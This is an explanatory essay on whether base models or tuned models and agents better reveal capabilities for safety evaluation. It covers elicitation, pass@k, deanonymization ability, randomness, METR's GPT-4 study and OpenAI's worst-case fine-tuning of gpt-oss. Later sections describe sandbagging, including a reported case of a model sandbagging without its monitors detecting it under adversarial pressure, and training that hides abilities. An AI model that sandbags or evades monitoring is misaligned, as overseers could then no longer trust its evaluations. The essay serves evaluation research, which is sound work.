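# Are base language models useful for alignment research and capability evaluation?

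## Base models, tuned models and agents

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it produces a probable continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants all begin as base models. Their developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, and often connect them to software that lets them run programs or browse the web. Some AI safety researchers think base models deserve study as well as the finished assistants, either because they may show dangerous abilities that are hidden in the assistants, or because it is useful to study a model with fewer of an assistant's habits. Others think base models are mostly the wrong thing to study.

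Post-training is all the training done after the base model exists, and a tuned model is one that has been through it. A scaffold is a program that runs the actions a model chooses and returns the results to the model. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal, and a trajectory is the record of those steps on one task.

### From text predictor to agent

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, scores and saved copies (checkpoints) from every training stage of an open model family built at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes it a good one to follow. Pretraining came first and took most of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights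 to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which amounts to making the token that really came next more probable. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a physics textbook from a forum quarrel. The team can only choose how much of each to include.

Mid-training uses the same training objective as pretraining but on different text. For Olmo 3, the team ran two parallel passes over 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and merged the two resulting models. The model's combined mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 and its coding score from 29.8 to 39.7, on less than 4% of the tokens used in pretraining. A later stage of training on long documents lowered the mathematics score somewhat. The team deliberately included instructions with responses and passages of worked reasoning in the mix. When they compared an earlier version of the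 mix with and without this material, the resulting base models averaged 50.7 with it and 48.8 without. So the training data of a current base model may already include many assistant-style answers and, in some newer models, records of agents at work.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on next-token prediction, using requests paired with good responses. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, these responses contained long synthetic reasoning before the answer. After this stage, the model reliably follows a question with an answer.

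The next stage in the classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Olmo's team instead used direct preference optimisation, which has much the same aim but needs no reward model. It raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that NVIDIA did train with RLHF. In one part of that training, a reward model compared each new response with a fixed response from another company's model.

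Reinforcement learning on checkable answers puts a test in place of a preference. In one of NVIDIA's training sets the model writes C++ programs for Olympiad-level problems, a machine compiles and runs them, and the reward is 1 if the program earns full credit and 0 otherwise. In this kind of training, as in RLHF, the weights move so as to increase

E[R(x, y)], with y sampled from the model itself,

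where x is the request, y the whole response and R its reward. The text that training works on no longer comes from a corpus. The model generates it, and what counts is how the whole attempt turned out.

Scores from Olmo 3's post-training show that the stages pull in different directions:

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
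|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference tuning raised chat quality by more than nine points. Reinforcement learning then erased that entire gain but improved nearly everything else in the table. A claim about the effect of "post-training" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which stage it refers to.

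The scaffold is added last and changes no weights. It writes a prompt containing the task, the available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model generates text, and the scaffold finds the action in it, such as a shell command, runs it, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the step limit. The choice of scaffold matters a lot. In an experiment by NVIDIA's engineers, one fine-tuned checkpoint solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in a scaffold called OpenHands and 58.0% in Claude Code, though the OpenHands figure came from a separate evaluation. For the finished model, the best of six scaffolds on one benchmark was not the best on another. Developers also train models inside this loop. NVIDIA gave one of its intermediate models whole tasks to do with a terminal, a code repository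 or a search tool, allowing up to two hours for each attempt.

### One request, three prompts

Suppose someone wants to know which program is using port 8080 on a Linux machine. A tuned model gets the question and gives the command. With a base model the result depends heavily on how the request looks on the page. (The continuations here are illustrations of what is probable, not recorded outputs.)

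A base model given only the question "Which program is using port 8080 on my Linux machine?" might well continue with "I've tried restarting but I still get the error. Any help appreciated," because on the web a line like that often opens a forum post. It could also answer the question or list similar ones.

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. For instance, the question about the port might follow three other Linux questions, each answered with a one-line command. The text then looks like a list in which every question has a short, correct answer, so the next line is probably a command such as "lsof -i :8080".

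The third way is to start a document that would naturally contain the answer. If a page is headed "Troubleshooting network services" and its last line is "To find the process that is holding a port, run", a base model will probably continue with the same command, followed by a paragraph on how to read its output.

The weights are identical in all three cases, but the prompts give different evidence about what kind of text this is and who is writing it, and the model's probabilities depend on that evidence. A prompt that reads like the work of a careless author therefore makes careless continuations more probable. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, a history of how developers test their models, evaluation prompts for base models included worked examples because such models cannot handle a question on its own. This limitation is probably weaker in base models whose mid-training included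 instructions and responses.

Formatting alone can ruin a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues mid-trained models on instruction data that contained the special markers chat software uses to separate speakers. The resulting base models kept printing those markers, and their score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. When ordinary text replaced the markers, the score was 46.02.

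Agent tasks make this harder, because standard scaffolds are built for models that follow a system prompt and a fixed tool-call format. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, argue for treating base models as "continuation models rather than incomplete chat models". Their prompt looks like a log of someone's work at a terminal, with notes, commands and outputs, and begins with a few steps from a tuned model's trajectory on the same task. The base model continues the log, and the scaffold runs each command in it.

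### In what sense a base model is "non-agentic"

People often call base models non-agentic, which is right as a description of their training. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to better predict the next token in a fixed corpus. The model's outputs don't affect the text that follows, so pretraining can't reinforce an output for leading to a good result, as reinforcement learning does.

Text generated by a base model can still be goal-directed. People wrote much of the training corpus while pursuing goals such as debugging programs, negotiating contracts and planning campaigns. To predict the next line of a skilled system administrator's log, the model has to give high probability to the commands such an administrator would try next, given the output of the last one. The view of language models as simulators of the people and processes behind text starts from this observation. If a scaffold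 runs the predicted commands, they take effect on a real machine. The goal comes from the text, though, so a different prompt brings a different goal or none.

Qin and colleagues found that some base models submitted their work before editing a single file or kept repeating the same command, and the team had to add a one-time hint for each case. A plausible explanation is that a log that ends too soon is still an ordinary log, and training a model only to predict text doesn't penalize it for leaving a bug unfixed.

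"Non-agentic" therefore fairly describes how a base model was trained, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do when run in a loop.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, a model may be able to find a security hole in a program but decline to look for one. A test that only asks it to look will record the refusal and provide little evidence of its skill.

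Elicitation is the use of prompting, scaffolding or further training to get a model to show what it can do. A low score may reflect a weak model or weak elicitation, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. In a March 2024 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, put the base version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold, with a demonstration of agent behaviour in the prompt. The model had a success rate of 5% (±2) on a mixed set of tasks, while a tuned version of GPT-4 reached 30% (±6) in the same scaffold. METR had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought better results were likely, so the 5% is best read as a lower bound on what the base model could do.

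A helpful-only model is one that its developer has tuned to follow instructions without training it to refuse some tasks. Testers can use it to avoid refusals, so they don't need the base model for that purpose alone.

Propensity is hard to define for a base model because the model always continues some text, so it is never quite unprompted. Testers can still count how often a behaviour appears under a given kind of prompt. Refusal, for example, can begin before post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, an online write-up of experiments on small open models, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their chat-tuned versions refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones.

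### Counting successes: pass@k

Because models sample their output, one attempt at a task may fail where another succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The tester draws n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that succeed, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

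If two of eight attempts at a task succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. For pass@4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. This formula is unbiased because it averages over all groups of k attempts, each of which is a fair trial of k attempts. Computing 1 − 0.75⁴ from the 25% instead gives 68%, and that method's estimates are too low on average. A benchmark's score is the mean over its tasks.

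Qin and colleagues gave base models eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. In one scaffold, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a pass@1 of 7.38% and a pass@8 of 24.20%, and it solved no task all eight times. If every task were equally hard for it, its pass@8 would have been about 46%, so its successes must be concentrated in a minority of tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base had a pass@1 of 34.23% and a pass@8 of 56.20%, and it solved 67 tasks all eight times. Pass@1 comes closer to what a user can expect from one try, and pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring capability. Extra attempts help a user in practice only if the user can tell which one worked. This is easy with a test suite, but for a laboratory protocol it may require the expertise that the user lacks.

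### Two separate questions

The question of whether base models are useful can have different answers for capability evaluation and for alignment research. Tests for dangerous capabilities aim to find the most that anyone could get a model to do, so testing a base model is useful only if it reveals something that testing a tuned model would miss, or reveals it sooner. In alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, a model that performs badly as an agent can still be an excellent point of comparison.

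The forum post *run evals on base models too* argues for testing base models because reinforcement learning from feedback may train a model to stop displaying an ability without removing it. A reply argues that developers do not train away agency or software skill, because these are what the models are for, but that refusals on tasks such as bioweapons and cybercrime are a serious concern. A middle position is to test a helpful-only model. Others want base-model tests mainly for early warning, since they can be run before post-training begins.

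Some alignment researchers want to compare base models with tuned ones to find out whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or later training. Others would use base models as tools for writing and thinking about alignment, because nobody has trained them to pursue results. A third group holds that the behaviour worth worrying about arises when training rewards results, so researchers should study the agents that such training produces.

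## The case for testing base models

People who want developers to test base models give two main reasons, neither of which depends on the other. First, post-training may hide an ability without removing it, in which case testers who see only the tuned model will underestimate what it can do. Second, testers can write tests only for dangers they have already thought of, whereas long, open-ended work with a base model may reveal others.

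### An ability that training hides

In 2024 a critic complained that Google DeepMind was running its capability tests on models trained with RLHF, or with a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback, rather than on their base models. To show what could go wrong, the critic imagined a chess program whose trainers reward it for giving a human opponent a hard game and punish it for winning. After enough training, the program loses nearly every game narrowly. Because Elo ratings depend only on results, its rating falls far below what it was before the training. But to lose narrowly to both a club player and a grandmaster, the program must be able to play at both levels and control how the game ends. It must still have most of its chess knowledge, and it may even be stronger than any human.

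For the same thing to happen with a real and dangerous ability, pretraining has to have produced the ability, and post-training has to make the model less likely to show it while leaving it usable. The base model also has to show the ability under test, since a base model that fails the task looks just as weak as a tuned model that has the ability but doesn't show it.

The critic acknowledged that the analogy has limits. Rewarding a program for both playing well and losing somewhat resembles training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but the critic did not claim that developers reward anything like that, and meant only to show that rewards can hide an ability. Human testers playing against such a program might well notice something odd. A base-model test can also miss abilities gained in later training. If the training made the program stronger while teaching it to lose, testing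 the earlier version would understate its strength too, and the critic had no test to suggest for that case.

Chess came up again in the discussion that followed, as an example of how a prompt's format can affect a model's performance. Most of the chess in a model's training text is in game notation, a header with the players' names followed by numbered moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". A prompt in that form that stops where the next move belongs is therefore likely to bring out the model's best play. If a user instead describes the position in a chat and asks for advice, the model has to apply its skill in a kind of text that contains much less good chess. One commenter expected the same to hold for any ability that comes mostly from pretraining, which would mean that tests in chat format generally understate such abilities.

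That argument is about prompts, though, and only indirectly about which model to test. A tester can also give a tuned model bare game notation to continue, if the developer's interface allows it. The base model's advantage is that it hasn't had the later training that makes a tuned model more likely to answer like an assistant.

### Dangers nobody has written a test for

A standard evaluation gives a tuned model a list of tasks and scores the results. In phishing, for example, an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or money. A tester can easily list the obvious steps, such as researching the target, inventing an identity and putting up a website on a convincing domain, and check whether a model can do each one. But an attacker could also infer private facts from what the target has posted online, such as the name of a second, anonymous account, and use them to win the target's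 trust. A tester could write a good test for that too, but only after somebody had realised that models might be able to do it.

Advocates of open-ended work compare it to Jane Goodall's study of chimpanzees, in which she spent years among them in the wild and recorded as much of their behaviour as she could. Controlled experiments give firmer answers to particular questions, and they might eventually have led to her discoveries. But the advocates think fieldwork is more likely to produce surprises, and to do so sooner, which matters when developers keep releasing stronger models.

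One practical reason the advocates do this fieldwork on base models is that a base model can carry on writing as the user, whereas an assistant mostly keeps to one role. Developers also train the assistant not to make things up, and the advocates think this makes it reluctant to make bold guesses, including correct ones. They report that GPT-4, as an assistant, often declined to answer questions as too speculative when it did have the answer.

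Researchers mainly hope that testing base models will improve their forecasts. A capability test can help them decide whether a particular model is dangerous, or it can help them predict what later models will do. To make predictions, they would like to measure an ability in a series of models and extend the trend, but they can only do this for abilities they have noticed. So an ability that is too weak to be useful today may still be worth measuring.

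Critics could object that testers' time is scarce and should go to abilities that would plainly matter in an AI takeover, such as breaking into secure accounts. The advocates reply that any list of such abilities is a guess, because there are many ways to reach the same end and some of them may appear only in stronger models. Critics could also say that the abilities found so far are unimpressive and just what one would expect of a text predictor. The advocates reply that many things look obvious afterwards, and that some of the examples surprised people who had spent a lot of time thinking about models' capabilities. The advocates are not arguing for dropping the usual tests.

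### Working out who wrote a text

The favourite example among people who argue for testing base models is a model that infers who wrote its prompt, an ability they call "truesight". Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, used the GPT-4 base model as a writing assistant. He set up a simulated conversation about something he was drafting, and the model's character kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. A Haskell programmer prompted the same model with two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, it generated a link that contained her name and led to the repository where she kept her drafts.

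Stories like these are hard to weigh as evidence, because anyone who reads enough continuations will find some that fit the author. Another user had the base model write several continuations of a personal essay as though it were a blog. One was a post listing opinions that the user held, thought rare, and didn't think the essay had hinted at. But it also listed opinions the user did not hold, and none of the continuations reflected the user's main interest at the time, which was AI.

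Someone with access to the GPT-4 base model gave it forum comments, each followed by the words "comment by", and read off the probabilities of the next token. The model assigned a probability of about 92% to a prolific essayist's name after one of his comments, and about 6% to a second author's name after one of hers.

The 92% looks like the better result, but a model might name a well-known regular after almost any comment on that subject. The tester corrected for this by comparing how probable a name was after its owner's comment and after the other person's:

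gain = ln p(name | own comment) − ln p(name | other person's comment)

The essayist's gain was 3.57, which multiplies the probability by about 35. The second author's was 7.00, a factor of about 1,100, so her comment raised the probability of her name from roughly 1 in 18,000 to 6%. The essayist's name had less room to rise because it was already at 2 or 3% after someone else's comment. With davinci-002, a weaker base model whose training data ended at the same date, both gains were about 1.4, a factor of four. The tester took the improvement over davinci-002 as a sign that the next generation would identify people reliably, and expected GPT-5 to pick out the second author.

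Two comments are a tiny sample, and the essayist had posted more than 11,000 on that forum. Still, the forecast has held up well. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from about 150 words. Another writer, who considers himself a very minor internet personality, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). He used a private chat and set his display name to "Unknown Visitor". Claude claimed to know nothing about him when he asked, but it reliably named him when he gave it his prose.

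Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report by far the largest measurement in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave models a single text and a simple prompt, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

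A model's ability to identify a writer depends on how much that person has published. *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* reports that the AI identified none of the author's friends from their drafts and passages. These friends have no substantial writing online under their own names. The piece also says that Piper writes in the typical style of her niche, which makes her name a good guess for anything in that style. The same applies to the essayist. Old writing may also be harder to identify. One blogger found that current models recognised three other passages but missed all four of the blogger's college application drafts from 2003.

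People working with a base model noticed an ability while it was still patchy, and correctly expected it to become reliable. That is good evidence for the value of open-ended exploration. It is much weaker evidence that post-training hides things, because Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.2 are tuned models. Even the tuned models of the time had the ability. When another user tried the essayist's comment on the public version of GPT-4, it named him in ten attempts out of ten, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in nine. A tester who thought to ask could have found the answer in the chat product, but the base model brought the matter up without being asked, as it did with Drexler.

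Post-training may even have strengthened the ability. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how much of an author's writing was in the pretraining data and on reasoning effort. The stored knowledge comes from pretraining, but developers train in long, deliberate reasoning afterwards. Finding out which matters more would require giving the same reviews to the base and tuned versions of one model.

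Agents can also identify people without recognising their style, by reasoning from what they say about themselves and looking it up. A base model with no scaffold can't do this. Anthropic has released anonymised interviews with scientists about how they use AI, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports that an agent with web search identified 9 of 125 interviewees this way. There is no answer key, so the researchers had to check these matches by hand.

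### Randomness and originality

Tasks where predictability is a handicap provide better evidence that post-training takes something away. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with four tuned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu, an open recipe that applies instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

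The researchers first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to evenly spread. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and by a standard statistical measure their answers were at least about ten times as far from uniform. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

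When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the results were less one-sided. Three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models now used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats, which a random process doesn't do. Truly random lists of ten most often contained three repeats, as did the base models' lists, while the most common count for every tuned model was zero.

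In the next experiments, being predictable put the models at a disadvantage. They played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and always played the move that beat their most likely one. They also played a version of hide-and-seek in which the program searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 at hide-and-seek.

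| Game and model size | Base | Tulu, instruction tuning | Tulu, preference tuning | Tulu, full recipe | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

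The base model scored best in every row, but its play was still far from random. At rock-paper-scissors, instruction tuning lowered the score by only a few points, and preference tuning lowered it more. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and at times Llama-Instruct was almost certain to play one move.

The training objectives suggest why. A model minimises its prediction loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. If similar passages continue in three ways equally often, the best prediction gives each a probability of one third. A model maximises expected reward, however, by putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits this effect without removing it. Instruction tuning keeps the prediction objective, which fits with its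 smaller losses at rock-paper-scissors.

Finally, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems on four everyday topics, such as coffee and sleep, and asked people to compare them in pairs. Each of the three models wrote five poems per topic. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Readers preferred one of its poems to all others on one topic, but its median rank for preference was only 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). If the people who compare responses for RLHF have similar tastes, their choices will push a model towards pleasant verse.

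It is unclear how much this matters for safety. An opponent can exploit a negotiator that it can predict, so a base model might bluff or bargain in ways that its tuned version can't. West and Potts suggest that the loss may actually be good for safety, because people use mixed strategies (choosing moves at random, with set probabilities) in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings. However, an agent can easily make up for the loss by running a line of code that picks a random number. The experiments also used models from 2024, and the trade-off may be different in current ones.

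### Which abilities post-training suppresses

The chess analogy suggests the wrong conclusion about the abilities that developers most want to sell. Developers reward models for succeeding at software engineering and mathematics, and scores mostly rise as a result, as they did for Olmo 3. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, the tuned version did far better than the base version in the same scaffold, which suggests that tuning also improves performance on agent tasks. Many of the dangers that worry evaluators, such as autonomous hacking, depend on these skills, so a tester who relied on the base model would probably underestimate those dangers.

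The analogy fits best where developers discourage a kind of help, as they do with biological weapons and cybercrime. A tuned model may refuse such a task, or perhaps make only a half-hearted attempt. But the small base models tested in *Base LLMs refuse too* also refused about half of the harmful requests they received. Opponents of base-model testing think a little fine-tuning would restore a tuned model's full effort. The critic who proposed the analogy agreed that a helpful-only model would outscore the base model, possibly by a lot, but was uneasy about anyone training such a model. This concern favours testing the base model, which every developer already has before post-training begins.

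Post-training can also weaken abilities that nobody set out to remove, such as behaving unpredictably or writing in a voice that isn't the assistant's. A helpful-only model may be no substitute for the base model here, because it still goes through instruction tuning and usually some form of preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which are the most likely causes of the narrowing that West and Potts measured. Of all the abilities considered here, these give the best reason to test the base model itself, but they also have the least evidence that losing them conceals anything dangerous.

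## The case for testing tuned models and agents instead

Opponents of base-model testing expect base models to keep scoring below tuned ones on long, open-ended tasks, even after a lot of work on the prompt, because developers train tuned models for software and agent work.

People who favor testing tuned models would rather use a helpful-only model to test the abilities that post-training suppresses. One participant in the forum discussion of the chess analogy suggested tuning that model for the specific tasks in the test.

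Much of the dispute is therefore empirical. It depends on how much worse base models do at agent tasks and how reliably extra fine-tuning restores what safety training suppressed.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The best-known evidence on the first point is METR's March 2024 experiment. METR wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after being evaluated. The developer could improve its prompts and tools, or someone could steal the weights and train them further. If such gains are usually large, an evaluation needs a wide safety margin.

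Davidson (2023) used the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques such as fine-tuning a model, teaching it to browse the web, asking it to think step by step and building it into an agent. The term is broader than "post-training" because it includes prompts and scaffolds.

METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families:

| Kind of task | Families | Tasks | Share of the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
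| Question answering and reasoning | 4 | 151 | 61% | Estimating a quantity without internet access |
| Coding and computer systems | 6 | 41 | 36% | Repairing a faulty server |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 2 | 2% | Solving a very easy hacking exercise |
| AI research | 1 | 1 | 1% | Fine-tuning an image classifier on photos of food |

The shares differ from the task counts because METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Scores had levelled off by that point.

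The team built four scaffolds. The basic one gave the model a short prompt, read its actions from plain text and ran them in Bash or Python. The second used OpenAI's chat format and function calls instead. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings of earlier actions chose among them.

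The scores given earlier, 5% (±2) for GPT-4-base and 30% (±6) for a tuned version OpenAI released in June 2023, both came from the basic scaffold (ranges are 95% confidence intervals). OpenAI's post-training thus added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. The tuned version scored 38% (±6) in the most elaborate scaffold, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

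METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It also suggested, more tentatively, that once a developer has done this competently, outsiders will find it hard to raise the model's abilities dramatically.

The first conclusion is well supported for GPT-4, but the size of the gap is not. METR spent little time on the base model's prompt. It also found that two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same tuned model. If small differences in prompting and scaffolding can lower a tuned model's performance that much, they could easily lower a base model's more. METR's figures don't separate tasks GPT-4-base lacked the skill for from tasks where it failed to keep acting as an agent.

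The choice of tasks may have widened the gap too. For some task families, METR first tried an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, and kept the family only if that agent had some success. But METR could have underestimated the possible gains, because it left many obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

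The choice of tasks is a more serious limit on what the experiment shows about hidden abilities. The tasks included answering hard questions and repairing servers, which developers want their models to do. The two hacking exercises made up about 2% of the score, and METR did not design the set to test dangerous abilities. The experiment therefore supports the opponents on skills that developers reward, but gives almost no evidence on skills that they discourage.

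The models METR tested are also old. Some newer base models can repair real software bugs in a suitable scaffold, and post-training now often includes long reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so today's gap could be smaller or larger than the one METR measured.

### Dangers defined by what an agent does

Even if base models were easy to prompt, there would be another reason to test agents: developers define some of their danger levels by whole jobs that a model completes on its own. OpenAI puts a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

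A base model could have the knowledge for every step of such an attack and still fail the test, because it has to keep choosing useful steps for hours and recover when one goes wrong. A tester who supplied the opening of a plausible work log, or corrected the model whenever it drifted, would be doing part of the work that the threshold requires of the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a small trial in which two of the company's tuned models were given a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design project to plan and run by themselves. They had to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered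 no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. But in the long project, it got stuck checking its own work. There were only three runs, and the snapshot tested wasn't the finished model. Still, Anthropic gave weight to this kind of evidence when it judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 of developing novel weapons. Short questions would probably have missed the difference, whether Anthropic had tested the base or tuned versions of the models.

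### What a helpful-only model can miss

Making a helpful-only model seems to be fairly easy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from gpt-oss before releasing the model's weights. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero. With mild adjustment of the training settings, the method could preserve scores on general benchmarks.

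That supports the opponents' belief that modest fine-tuning can undo refusals. But a helpful-only model may still not show everything it can do, because refusals may not have been what held the score down. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, so training it to comply had no refusals to remove. It failed because it ran commands that took too long, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

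The model may also need tools or practice it hasn't had. Much of Wallace and colleagues' improvement in biology came from better use of a web browser. Even a cooperative model with the right tools depends on the person directing it. Anthropic considers it difficult and error-prone to get the most scientific help out of its models, even for expert researchers with a lot of experience using them.

A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. A model that sandbags may comply with every request, so a low refusal rate doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. This happened in adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors, and is not evidence that Astra does so by choice. But it means that a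 tester can't rely on monitoring alone to establish that the model is trying.

One way to look for sandbagging is to compare several versions of a model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's review of that model's documentation, quotes Anthropic's description of such a check. The company drew 1,000 records at random from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Another Claude model graded each record for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, and a researcher read the flagged records. They found no explicit sandbagging. Staff also looked by hand at cases where scores fell sharply between earlier and later checkpoints.

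This last step partly resembles what the critic who proposed the chess analogy wanted. A model that could do a task earlier in training but now fails it has either lost the ability or stopped showing it. Comparing two checkpoints that can both follow instructions is easier than comparing either with a base model, because a difference in score is less likely to come from the prompt. However, this comparison misses anything that post-training had already suppressed before the first checkpoint.

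### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer can go further and train the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task itself. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it, so a developer who tested only the released version would learn little about what attackers could do with it.

Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. Starting from a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model, they trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, each with suitable tools. They then ran OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests on both versions and compared the results with those of other models, including OpenAI's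 o3.

Comparing against o3 gave the team a reference point, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The team used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests and the ordinary product for the cybersecurity tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

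On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20%. A tester who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model knew nothing useful. Post-training had hidden an ability, and the researchers exposed it without going back to the base model.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. The model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had made training data specifically for that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

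In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In the harder exercises, which required a series of steps across a simulated network, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

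The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several actions at each step. Nothing it tried added more than four percentage points. More attempts would have helped in principle, but the team estimated that pass@k on the professional challenges would reach 75% only at 367 attempts. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

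According to the researchers, a little more practice at one kind of agent task made little difference because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent. This fits METR's second result, where a lot of extra work on an already tuned GPT-4 produced a gain too small to be sure of. In both studies, ordinary post-training had already produced most of the improvement testers could get in skills that developers want. The large gains in biology came where safety training had blocked the answers or where the model could make better use of a tool.

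According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these findings and concluded that the larger model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.
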